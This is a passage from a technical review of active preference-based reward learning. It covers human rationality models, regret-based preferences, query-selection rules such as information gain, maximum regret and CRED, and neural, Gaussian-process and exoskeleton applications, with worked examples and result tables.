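People's mistakes do more damage when β is set too high for their actual error rate. Suppose someone chooses a trajectory whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, while a wrong set of weights would make it 1 higher. The answer multiplies the odds of the wrong weights against the true ones by exp(β), which is 2.7 if β = 1 but 148 if β = 5. A short session may not include enough correct answers to offset the mistake.

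Underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. The program treats good answers as weak evidence, but still updates towards the true reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that if a person makes no mistakes, their true reward remains a best fit to the answers whatever β the program assumes. In simulated grids of coloured cells, overestimating β raised regret much more than underestimating it.

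Ghosal and colleagues also estimated β from the answers people gave when asked to follow a known reward function. With very noisy simulated users, the fitted value led to much better learning than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. But the calibration took 20 answers for each format, as many as Basu and colleagues asked for in a whole session. A designer who can't collect that many extra answers should choose a cautious value.

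The best format also depends on β. In simulations with the same β for both formats, demonstrations carried the most information when users were reliable, but comparisons carried more when users were noisy. A careless demonstrator can produce many trajectories that reveal little about the reward, while a comparison limits the person to two options that the program has picked for being informative. Always starting with demonstrations can therefore be the wrong choice for someone who struggles with the controls.

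In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by adding time pressure and slippery movement. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and was especially helpful when the program could choose between formats. It made no significant difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. But, as in Peng and colleagues' mushroom study, participants were following a reward function they had been given rather than their own tastes. Ghosal and colleagues also left out the time and effort each format takes.

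### Mistakes that aren't random

A single β can describe how noisy a person's answers are, but it can't fully describe someone who makes the same kind of mistake every time. For this reason, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that researchers need more realistic models of people. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped with demonstrations from short-sighted users, who gave too little weight to later rewards, but not with those from users who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

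*Human irrationality* (2021) separates the effect of a bias from the effect of misunderstanding it. When the program had the correct model of a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes hindered learning and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming that the person was only noisy harmed learning far more than the differences between biases did, including in a driving simulation. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one farther away. A program that assumes they considered both will infer that they don't value the larger one much.

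Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate the model of the person has to be. They first show that, with continuous actions, a person who differs only slightly from the model can lead the program to infer a completely wrong reward. The proof, however, relies on a hypothetical person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the program happened to observe.

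Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the weights. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) · D

where D measures how much the person's behaviour diverges from the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply the log-probability curves. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so an imperfect model can still be useful.

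Hong and colleagues tested this with demonstrations from ten people playing a lunar landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program had to infer the landing pad's position from these demonstrations. Its estimates improved steadily as its model of the player changed from a near-perfect pilot to one that flew like the participants.

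The guarantee covers demonstrations and doesn't automatically extend to comparisons. For a single comparison, the log of the choice probability is concave in the weights but flat in every direction perpendicular to ΔΦ. A similar guarantee for comparisons would need a set of pairs whose ΔΦ vectors span the weight space.

### Judging where a clip leads

The choice formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards. Suppose two cars start from the same position near a wall. Car A speeds towards it, and the clip ends just before the crash. Car B turns away with a scrape that reduces its reward by 5 units. Car A has 5 more units of reward within the clip, but most people would choose B because A is about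 to crash.

Knox and colleagues instead base the choice on each clip's regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. (This is different from the regret that measures how well a robot has learned.) If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

regret(ξ) = V(start) − R(ξ) − V(end)

where V is the highest reward obtainable from that state onwards. When both clips start in the same state, V(start) cancels out and the choice formula becomes

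P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ·ΔΦ + ΔV)))

where ΔV is the difference in V between the two end states. If the crash would cost 50 and B has nothing more to lose, ΔV is −50, so B is better by 45. If both clips run until the task is over, ΔV is zero and the two models agree. They can disagree about driving clips that stop in the middle of the road.

Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them to test whether regret or summed reward better describes how people choose. Regret predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to assigning probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 to each answer participants gave, so regret still left much of their behaviour unexplained.

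With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the other model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The choice of model can therefore affect convergence speed even if the queries and answers stay the same.

Comparing clips by summed reward can also leave the goal ambiguous. Adding 2 to the reward at every time step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But if the reward for each step was originally -1, it becomes +1, and a robot that should have hurried to its destination will avoid arriving. Comparing clips by regret can distinguish the two reward functions because they make different decisions optimal.

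However, the program has to estimate the best possible future for every candidate set of weights, which takes much more computation than adding up features. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

### Training people to fit the model

A designer can also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model without changing the underlying reward. In the first, they showed people each clip's summed reward or regret. The answers fitted the corresponding model better, and the learned rewards generally improved. A robot couldn't do this in practice, because calculating either quantity requires the reward it is trying to learn.

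The second method was to teach people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to make their choices. With ten people in each group, training significantly improved the fit to both models. Training on regret also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than no training did. Training on summed reward led to comparatively poor behaviour, so a better fit did not guarantee a better reward.

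When people trained on one game and then answered questions about another, the summed-reward training carried over but the regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason, since regret is harder to calculate and participants in the regret group reported more difficulty staying focused. Any time spent on training also adds to the human time needed to teach the robot.

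The third method changed only the wording of the question. This takes almost no effort, but it had significant effects only for certain models in certain settings.

### Response time as a free signal

A program can treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, as the method of Kaufmann and colleagues does, and this requires no extra effort from the person. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for A or B builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. A larger difference in reward makes the evidence build up faster.

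In the simplest version, with thresholds set to match the ordinary choice formula at β = 1, the average decision time is proportional to tanh(x/2)/x, where x = θ·ΔΦ.

| Reward difference x | Chance of choosing A | Decision time relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 8 | >0.99 | 0.25 |

As preference strength rises from 0 to 1, the choice changes much more than the response time, whereas from 4 to 8 the choice barely changes but the time halves. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which also assumes a linear reward, likewise reports that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong. Response times could therefore make easy questions more useful, since the program can learn from them even when it can already predict which option the person will pick.

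In practice, the program has to estimate how response time relates to preference, and the estimate may be wrong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a training method in which small errors in that estimate don't bias the learned reward. With enough data, the method learns at the same rate as one given the true average response time for every query. In tests on preferences between images, it significantly outperformed learning from choices alone.

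Neither this result nor Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations show how much response times would help with robot trajectories. People can take in a picture at a glance, but a driving clip lasts several seconds, and someone may decide long before it ends.

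## Whether faster convergence on the weights gives better behaviour

Many of the gains in convergence speed are gains in how quickly the weights become accurate. But the person sees only the robot's behaviour, and the quality of that behaviour doesn't always match the accuracy of the weights.

Suppose a passenger's true weights are 0.98 for speed and 0.2 for distance from other cars. On a familiar road, the car can follow three trajectories, with (speed, distance) totals of (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), and the passenger prefers the first. On a new road, the choices are (3, 0) and (2.5, 10). The passenger prefers the second, which gives up a little speed for a lot of distance. The table compares three learners.

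| Learned weights | Alignment | Regret on the familiar road | Regret on the new road |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0 | 1.51 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.66 | 0 | 1.51 |

The first learner has almost the right weights but loses a third of the available reward on the new road. The second does worst on the familiar road and best on the new one. The third learner's weights wrongly imply that the passenger likes to be close to other cars, yet it drives perfectly on the familiar road.

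Accurate weights do offer some protection. The robot chooses ξ̂ because it scores at least as well as ξ* under the learned weights, and it follows that

regret ≤ |θ* − θ̂| · |Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ̂)|

A small error in the weights can therefore cause a large loss only where the two trajectories have very different features, as on the new road. This limit applies in every setting, whereas low regret on one road does not guarantee low regret on another.

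### Asking about the costliest mistake

Wilde, Kulić and Smith argue in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) that a program should choose its questions by their effect on behaviour. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the Driver task and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were evenly spread, but the losses in behaviour fell into a few distinct levels, even though the car's controls are continuous. Many different weights produce nearly the same driving, so a question that only distinguishes between those weights doesn't improve it.

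Their method, maximum-regret selection, looks for two sets of weights that are both plausible and would be costly to confuse. Let ξ_A and ξ_B be the best trajectories under θ_A and θ_B. For the driving tasks, the cost of acting on θ_A when the person's weights are really θ_B is

r(θ_A, θ_B) = 1 − θ_B·Φ(ξ_A) / θ_B·Φ(ξ_B)

which is the share of the reward that the person would lose. The program shows the person the pair ξ_A and ξ_B that maximises

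b(θ_A) · b(θ_B) · [r(θ_A, θ_B) + r(θ_B, θ_A)]

The three candidates from the background section, (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), can be compared on the familiar road. Confusing the speed-only candidate with the distance-only one would lose all the reward in either direction, so the sum in brackets is 2. Confusing the speed-only candidate with the balanced one gives a sum of only 0.58. If all three candidates are equally likely at first, the program therefore starts by asking the person to choose between (3, 0) and (0, 3), the same question that information gain would pick. If the person chooses the faster drive, the distance-only candidate becomes unlikely, and the program moves on to (3, 0) against (2, 2). It would never choose a question to distinguish (0.7, 0.7) from (0.8, 0.6), because (2, 2) is the best drive under both.

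Wilde and colleagues tested maximum regret against information gain over ten comparison questions, running each of three tasks 200 times with noisy simulated users. In the four-feature Driver task, information gain learned more accurate weights, but the resulting driving was about equally good. Maximum regret produced better driving between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly better at the end.

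The differences were larger in the other two tasks. In a version of Driver with extra features, such as lateral acceleration, maximum regret had nearly converged on the best driving by the eighth question. Information gain made little progress after the sixth and ended with a median loss of about 5%. In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 zones that the user had marked as good or bad for robot traffic. The two methods learned the 19 weights equally badly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain still had an average loss of about 15% after eight.

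Maximum regret also produced easier questions, since the two trajectories in each question differ a lot in reward. In Driver, the average chance of a correct answer was 94%, compared with 84% for information gain. In the building, it was 99% for both, so easier questions can't explain the faster learning there.

The method needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and the evidence for it comes entirely from simulated users. It also doesn't always beat information gain. In the driving task of Wilde and colleagues' slider study, where the two methods chose from the same trajectories, both reached a relative reward of 0.97 with choices and 1 with sliders, although information gain had much higher alignment.

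### How well each measure predicts behaviour elsewhere

Wilde and colleagues tested whether low regret on the training road carries over to other roads, using 40 sets of true weights and 200 estimates of each. They measured each estimate's error on one Driver road, then its loss of reward on five others where the second car started from a different position.

| Task | Correlation of loss in training with loss in new scenarios | Correlation of weight error with loss in new scenarios |
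|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driver with extra features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | None | None |

In both driving tasks, behaviour in training predicted behaviour in new settings much better than the weights did. Weights with an alignment above about 0.98 gave perfect driving on all the Driver roads, but below that level the losses varied widely. Neither measure helped for the mobile robot, because each feature described one zone of the building. Learning the route from the entrance to the lift may give the robot no information about the zones on another route.

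The five test roads were close variants of the training road, so the correlation of 0.92 doesn't show that low regret would carry over to a different kind of road. On the new road in the opening example, which changes what the car can do, the learner that behaved worst in training did best.

A similar concern applies to other methods that aim at behaviour. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone. Both of its sensible routes pick up the cherry and miss the pear, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A program that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods.

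Lindner and colleagues' program finds the two plausible behaviours whose difference in reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that gives the most information about that difference. It doesn't have to show the person those two behaviours, so it can also use ratings or shorter clips. In one test, a simulated swimmer had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings, the program's regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 when it maximised information about the reward and 11.8 when it chose clips at random. The learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. On Driver, the improvement over maximising information about the reward was small. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may be a poor choice for learning a reward that has to work in other environments, because it ignores whatever doesn't matter in the current one.

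How much a program can safely ignore depends on where the robot will be used. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) had a program ask a simulated expert which move to make on a grid, one square at a time. When the robot could start from only two squares, asking about possible mistakes, weighted by how often the robot would visit each square, led to zero regret within 50 questions, while asking for information about the reward did worse. Without the weighting, questions about mistakes did no better than questions about the reward. When the robot could start anywhere, the two approaches did about equally well.

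An agent can also behave well during training even when the learned reward is faulty. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that most studies judge a reward by the agent that trained alongside it. Their experiments focus on failures that appear when someone reuses the learned reward to train a new agent from scratch.

### Letting the designer decide what matters

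Maximum regret treats two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same best trajectory. A designer may want something else, such as a reward that ranks every trajectory correctly or works on a different robot. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function f(θ, θ′) that scores how similar two rewards are in the ways that matter. The program then picks the question after which two weight vectors drawn from the belief would be most similar on average. It maximises

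Σ_a E[P(a | θ, q) · P(a | θ′, q) · f(θ, θ′)] / E[P(a | θ, q)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers and θ and θ′ are independent draws from the current belief. The formula reweights a single set of samples, so it avoids the repeated sampling that usually makes minimising expected error too slow.

Suppose the three candidates are equally likely and the robot will work on a road that allows only (3, 0) and (2, 2). The speed-only candidate would choose (3, 0), and the other two would choose (2, 2). The designer sets f to 1 for a pair of candidates that choose the same trajectory and 0 otherwise, so the score is the probability that two randomly drawn candidates choose the same trajectory. The score is 0.56 before any question.

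| Question, ΔΦ | Information gain (bits) | Expected probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| (1, −4) | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The first question mainly separates the distance-only candidate from the other two. The second mainly separates the speed-only candidate from the others, which is the distinction that matters on this road. Both questions have the same information gain. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their formula, in which f is the logarithm of the updated belief.

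They tested three versions of f. One checks whether each reward predicts the answers the other implies. Another compares the probabilities the two rewards assign to a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, an existing measure of the distance between reward functions, which ignores differences that can't change the best behaviour. The designer can calculate the first two on trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about trajectories from somewhere else.

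All three experiments involved such a change of setting, and simulated users gave the answers. In the first, the reward had 15 features, and 10 of them were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second, the questions were about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the program had to learn where another model should hold the spoon. In the third, the program learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum.

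The new method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. Each version of f usually did best on its own measure, though on the forum comments the version based on predicted answers eventually did best on both measures used. These results support choosing questions with the final setting in mind. However, the new method used sample trajectories or queries from that setting, and information gain didn't. The scores also measured agreement between rewards rather than how well a robot performed the task.

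### Changing the setting as well as the trajectories

A designer who can't say where the robot will work has nothing to put into f. CRED (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design) addresses this by asking the person about settings that the program invents. For example, if no route in the training area crosses grass, comparing routes there can't reveal how much the person minds grass. The program can change a gravel path to grass on the map and then ask the person to compare routes on the changed map.

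The method has two nested searches. In the inner one, the program samples weight vectors from its belief and keeps a varied subset. For each, it asks what the robot would do if those were the true weights, and plans the best trajectory. This is the counterfactual reasoning. It then finds the pair of planned trajectories with the highest information gain. The outer search changes the environment e, such as the terrain or the positions of objects, to make that best pair as informative as possible:

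max over e of [max over (ξ_A, ξ_B) possible in e of information gain(ξ_A, ξ_B; e)]

Trying every environment would take too long, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next environment to try based on the results so far. Like ordinary information gain, CRED still chooses questions to learn about the weights, but it has many more questions to choose from.

The clearest test of transfer is in an earlier paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025). A program learned terrain preferences on one 15-by-15 grid, and the researchers tested what it had learned on three others. In a second task, the program learned from a small invented street network and then planned deliveries on real streets, where distances and travel times covered a much wider range. Ten simulated users, each with different weights,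 answered the questions. The table shows how much of the true reward the program lost, on average, in the new settings.

| How the program made its questions | Loss on new grids | Loss on real streets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain over random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Trajectories planned from the average weights | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same, with environment design | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Counterfactual reasoning only | 4.54% | 1.72% |
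| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED cut the loss by 84% on the grids and 97% on the streets compared with the best alternative. It also converged within 15 questions, while information gain over random trajectories took about 25 when it converged. But the losses varied widely, and CRED's lead was statistically significant only on the grids. On the streets, the best alternative's loss was already so small that CRED had little room to improve on it. Neither part of CRED achieved much alone, and on the streets each did worse than random trajectories.

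The 2026 version measured accuracy differently, as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. Tung and colleagues report final correlations of 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot carrying coffee over a table and 0.906 for delivery routes. CRED usually beat versions that picked environments at random, so searching for informative environments helped. The exception was the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments did well, perhaps because they didn't have to reach the goal and so covered more combinations of features.

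In a study with 25 people, each answered six questions per method in the coffee and delivery tasks. In the coffee task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, but the difference was not significant. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer and less demanding. The researchers had told them which preferences to express, so the study doesn't show whether people's own preferences stay the same in an invented setting. If someone minds grass only because the lawn outside their house is muddy, their answers about an imaginary lawn could mislead the robot.

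### How the ranking changes with the measure

What the person sees while teaching also matters, and it can reverse the order again. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing four trajectories for a simulated user to rank. CMA-ES is an optimiser that samples trajectories around its current best guess and moves towards those the user ranks highly. CMA-ES-IG takes the same samples but shows a more varied selection. The table gives averages over 30 rankings with eight features.

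| Method | Alignment | Regret | Reward of the trajectories shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | 0.331 | −0.001 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.479 | 0.688 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.393 | 0.746 |

Information gain was best on the first two measures and far behind on the third. *Improving through Interaction* explains that it fell behind because it favours options that tie under the current estimate and differ as much as possible in other ways. In this task, such options have a reward close to zero once the estimate is accurate, so the robot keeps showing mediocre behaviour however much it has learned. In a study by Dennler and colleagues, users found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the other two.

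If a robot will repeat one task in one place, the right measure is regret in that place, and a program that ignores irrelevant weights will need fewer questions. If the robot will work in several known settings, the right measure is average regret over a sample of them. Weight alignment is more useful when nobody can list the settings in advance, because accurate weights limit the loss in all of them. It also suits researchers who want to understand a person's preferences rather than act on them. If the person has to stay willing to teach, the reward of the trajectories shown should be tracked too.

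In studies with real people, the usual substitute is a score for predicting held-out answers, which can also mislead. Wilde and colleagues point out that noise can inflate this score, because a model that expects erratic answers is penalised little for bad predictions.

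## Whether the gains last with many features or neural reward models

Most results so far come from rewards with four to ten named features, each with one weight. Engineers can't always write such a list, for example when a robot sees only camera images. Even with the right list, a person's preferences may not fit a weighted sum. A neural network can represent far more complicated rewards, but it makes almost every step of the method harder.

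With a neural reward model, the first difficulty is representing the belief over the parameters. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units is small by current standards, yet it has 5,377 parameters. A normal distribution over them has a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. The logarithm of the choice probability is also no longer concave in the parameters, so the belief can have many separate peaks.

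Scoring a query becomes harder too. With a linear reward and β = 1, a comparison adds the matrix

p(1 − p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ

to what the program knows about the weights, where p is the probability that the person picks A. The program can calculate this for thousands of pairs in moments. With a network, it has to replace ΔΦ with a local approximation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

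Feature queries require a list of features to offer the person. The program has no such list if the network's inputs are pixels and its internal units have no names.

### Clips and ensembles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was possible to train neural reward models from comparisons. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Meanwhile, the agent practised on the current learned reward, and this practice supplied new clips to compare.

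Instead of maintaining a full belief over possible rewards, the program trained three networks on different random samples of the answers. It then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. If the networks put the probability of choosing A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair was worth asking about. If all three put it at 0.5, they agreed, and the program skipped the pair. Information gain would also favor the first pair over the second, but three networks are a very rough sample of the possible rewards.

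With 700 answers, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. In the Atari games, people gave 5,500 answers, and some agents did better than those trained on the true score while others did much worse. Each answer took three to five seconds, so teaching a task took between 30 minutes and five hours. The researchers also used 900 answers, given in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

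Active selection had mixed results. When Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random pairs, using simulated answers, performance improved on some tasks. The timing of the questions mattered more. An agent that learned only from comparisons made at the start of training sometimes played Pong without trying to score, because the learned reward penalized losing a point but captured little else. The robots also learned far more from comparisons of clips than from comparisons of single frames.

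The paper argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. This reasoning applies to paid contractors who can label clips for an afternoon, but not to someone teaching a robot at home, who may give up after 20 questions.

### Mixed results since then

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations and beat an imitation-learning baseline in seven of nine games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they chose their pairs at random, but the survey concludes that choosing by uncertainty often works better. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement between networks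 to choose queries throughout, because an earlier benchmark had found that this reliably produced the best policies.

Researchers have since tried active selection on language models, where people compare two written responses. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), choosing responses using uncertainty estimates required far fewer queries than passive sampling. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) worked with a nine-billion-parameter model. Their program matched a standard method that used 200,000 simulated answers, while using fewer than 20,000 itself.

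Query selection accounts for only part of that tenfold gain. The standard method collected all its answers about responses from the original model, while the new method updated both the reward and the language model after every 64 answers. Asghari and colleagues also changed the training rule to stop performance from collapsing partway through.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection had almost no advantage over random pairs in models with up to seven billion parameters, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. They suggest that a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. But they tested only one selection rule, which picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. If the prediction is right, the answer to a pair with a difference of 3 provides at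 most 0.28 bits of information. A rule based on information gain would usually avoid such pairs, so the result is stronger evidence against the rule they tested than against active selection in general.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. Suppose a program estimates that two responses differ in reward by 3 ± 2 and that two others differ by 0.3 ± 0.5. Many standard methods would query the first pair because its uncertainty is greater. Zhao and Jun would query the second because it is less clear which response is better. With a linear reward over the features of each response pair, their method needed fewer labels than earlier ones on real preference datasets. But it aims to predict every comparison correctly, including the close ones, which is more than most robots need.

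### Gaussian-process rewards

A *Gaussian process* does without weights and keeps a belief about the reward itself. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. For every trajectory it gives a best guess and a margin of error, which shrinks near trajectories the person has already judged. A typical measure of similarity is

k(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−κ |Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)|²)

where κ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. At κ = 1, two trajectories whose features are 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.78, and an answer about one says a lot about the other. At a distance of 2 the similarity is 0.02, and the answer says almost nothing.

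Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, worked out how to update this belief from comparisons and choose the pairs by information gain. They compared the Gaussian process with a linear reward model in simulations of Driver and Tosser, using up to 200 queries. The Gaussian process predicted new answers better when the true reward included squared terms. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

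Information gain also beat random pairs, though this depended partly on the test set. The researchers spread their test trajectories evenly over the range of features. They point out that a test set full of dull trajectories, such as a car that barely moves, could make random pairs look just as good or better.

Ten people then taught a Fetch robot a kind of mini-golf. Each person secretly gave eight targets different scores, and the robot varied only the speed and angle of its shots. A linear reward can favour hard or soft shots and left or right, but it is always highest at an extreme, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Each method learned from 15 answers.

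| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of final shot (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The first method's leads in accuracy and ratings were both significant. The ratings are the stronger evidence, because each person answered only five test comparisons and the difference in accuracy was about six answers out of 50. The ratings also suggest that the form of the reward mattered more here than the choice of questions, since random questions with a flexible reward led to better shots than carefully chosen questions with a linear one. However, the task was unusually hard for a linear reward, and an engineer who knew where the targets were could have added the distance to each one as a feature.

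The method still needs a short, hand-designed list of features. Bıyık and colleagues mention that a longer list takes more computation, but it also stops answers about some trajectories from generalising to others. If trajectories are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, the average squared distance between two of them is d/6 for d features. At κ = 1, the similarity at that distance is 0.72 with two features, 0.19 with ten and practically zero with 100. Learning the reward then requires either assuming that it is much smoother or asking many more questions.

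### A belief over 200 directions

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* returns to neural networks but keeps a belief over only a few combinations of their parameters. The method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and records how the parameters move during training. It then extracts the 200 main directions of that movement. Any network it considers afterwards has the parameters

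w = w₀ + Au

where w₀ is the result of the initial training, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and u says how far to move along each. The belief is a normal distribution over u, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries instead of millions.

The program updates this belief with an extended Kalman filter, a tool engineers often use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The unknown here is u, and each answer is a measurement of it. Take a single direction, with a current mean m and variance s. Let p be the predicted probability of "A", h the rate at which p changes along the direction, and v the assumed noise in the answer. With y = 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", the update is

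K = sh / (h²s + v)

m′ = m + K(y − p)

s′ = s(1 − Kh)

Suppose s = 1 and v = 0.07, and the difference in reward between the two clips grows by 2 for each unit of movement along the direction. If the program assigns the clips equal reward, p and h are both 0.5, and the answer "A" moves the mean by 0.78 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.22. If the program already gave "A" a probability of 0.95, the same answer moves the mean by only 0.06 and cuts the variance only to 0.89.

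PreferenceEKF needs only the latest answer for each update, whereas the usual methods retrain on all of them. Over 60 queries, it was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times as fast as random sampling of the network's last layer. In tests on 12 simulated datasets of walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes, it predicted held-out answers significantly better than the ensemble and two other methods, and about as well as last-layer sampling.

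Choosing queries by information gain instead of at random improved prediction scores surprisingly little. The table shows each method's improvement, averaged over the whole session.

| Method | Improvement over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
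| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

PreferenceEKF led the ensemble by 0.05 with active queries and would have kept most of that lead with random ones, so nearly all of its advantage came from the belief. A program can also use a Laplace approximation to choose queries in other ways. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the program samples a reward from the belief, takes the response that scores highest, and then looks for a strong or uncertain alternative to compare it with.

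The main tests of PreferenceEKF used simulated answers with error rates of 5% to 15%. With crowd-sourced answers from real people, no method predicted well, and none did better with active selection than with random questions. The researchers suspect that the data mixed different people's preferences, which a belief distribution with a single peak cannot represent. The study therefore provides no evidence that active selection helps a neural reward model learn from one real person.

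Robots trained on the learned rewards also performed about equally well regardless of which active method was used. Predicting a person's answers more accurately did not improve the robots' behaviour, and more accurate estimates of the reward weights often don't improve it either.

PreferenceEKF did well on recordings from real robot arms, where a successful attempt counted as better than a failed one. It could also learn from images, but only after a pretrained network had reduced each clip to 512 numbers and the reward model had first been trained on 150 labelled pairs. It is still unknown whether it would work for rewards built on very large models.

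### When the robot can't predict the features

In all of these methods, the program has each trajectory's features before it asks a person about that trajectory. This isn't true of a walking aid such as a powered exoskeleton. The wearer may care about effort or stability, but nobody knows how a new setting affects either until they have walked with it.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) jointly learn a forward model that predicts the outcomes of each setting for the individual wearer and a Gaussian process that models how the wearer values those outcomes. In each round, the wearer tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

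Choosing by information gain is risky here because a promising comparison may depend on a bad prediction. The new rule, *boundary lookahead*, takes a set of settings that the program can't yet confidently rank against the current one. It then picks the trial that is expected to leave the least to learn about the whole set:

score = U(now) − E[U(after the trial)]

U is the average information gain still available from the set, and E averages over the possible outcomes and answers. A trial can score well if it reveals what the wearer wants or improves the forward model where it matters.

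Thirty simulated users valued eight outcomes and had randomly drawn, curved reward functions. The table shows how many queries each rule needed before the program predicted 90% of new answers correctly, and how long those queries would take at two minutes each.

| Querying rule | Queries to reach 10% error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
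| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Active selection clearly helped, but even the best rule would take nearly two working days. Much of that time goes on pairs with nearly equal rewards. On pairs whose rewards differed by at least 8% of the full range, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries, or under two hours. That would probably satisfy an exoskeleton designer.

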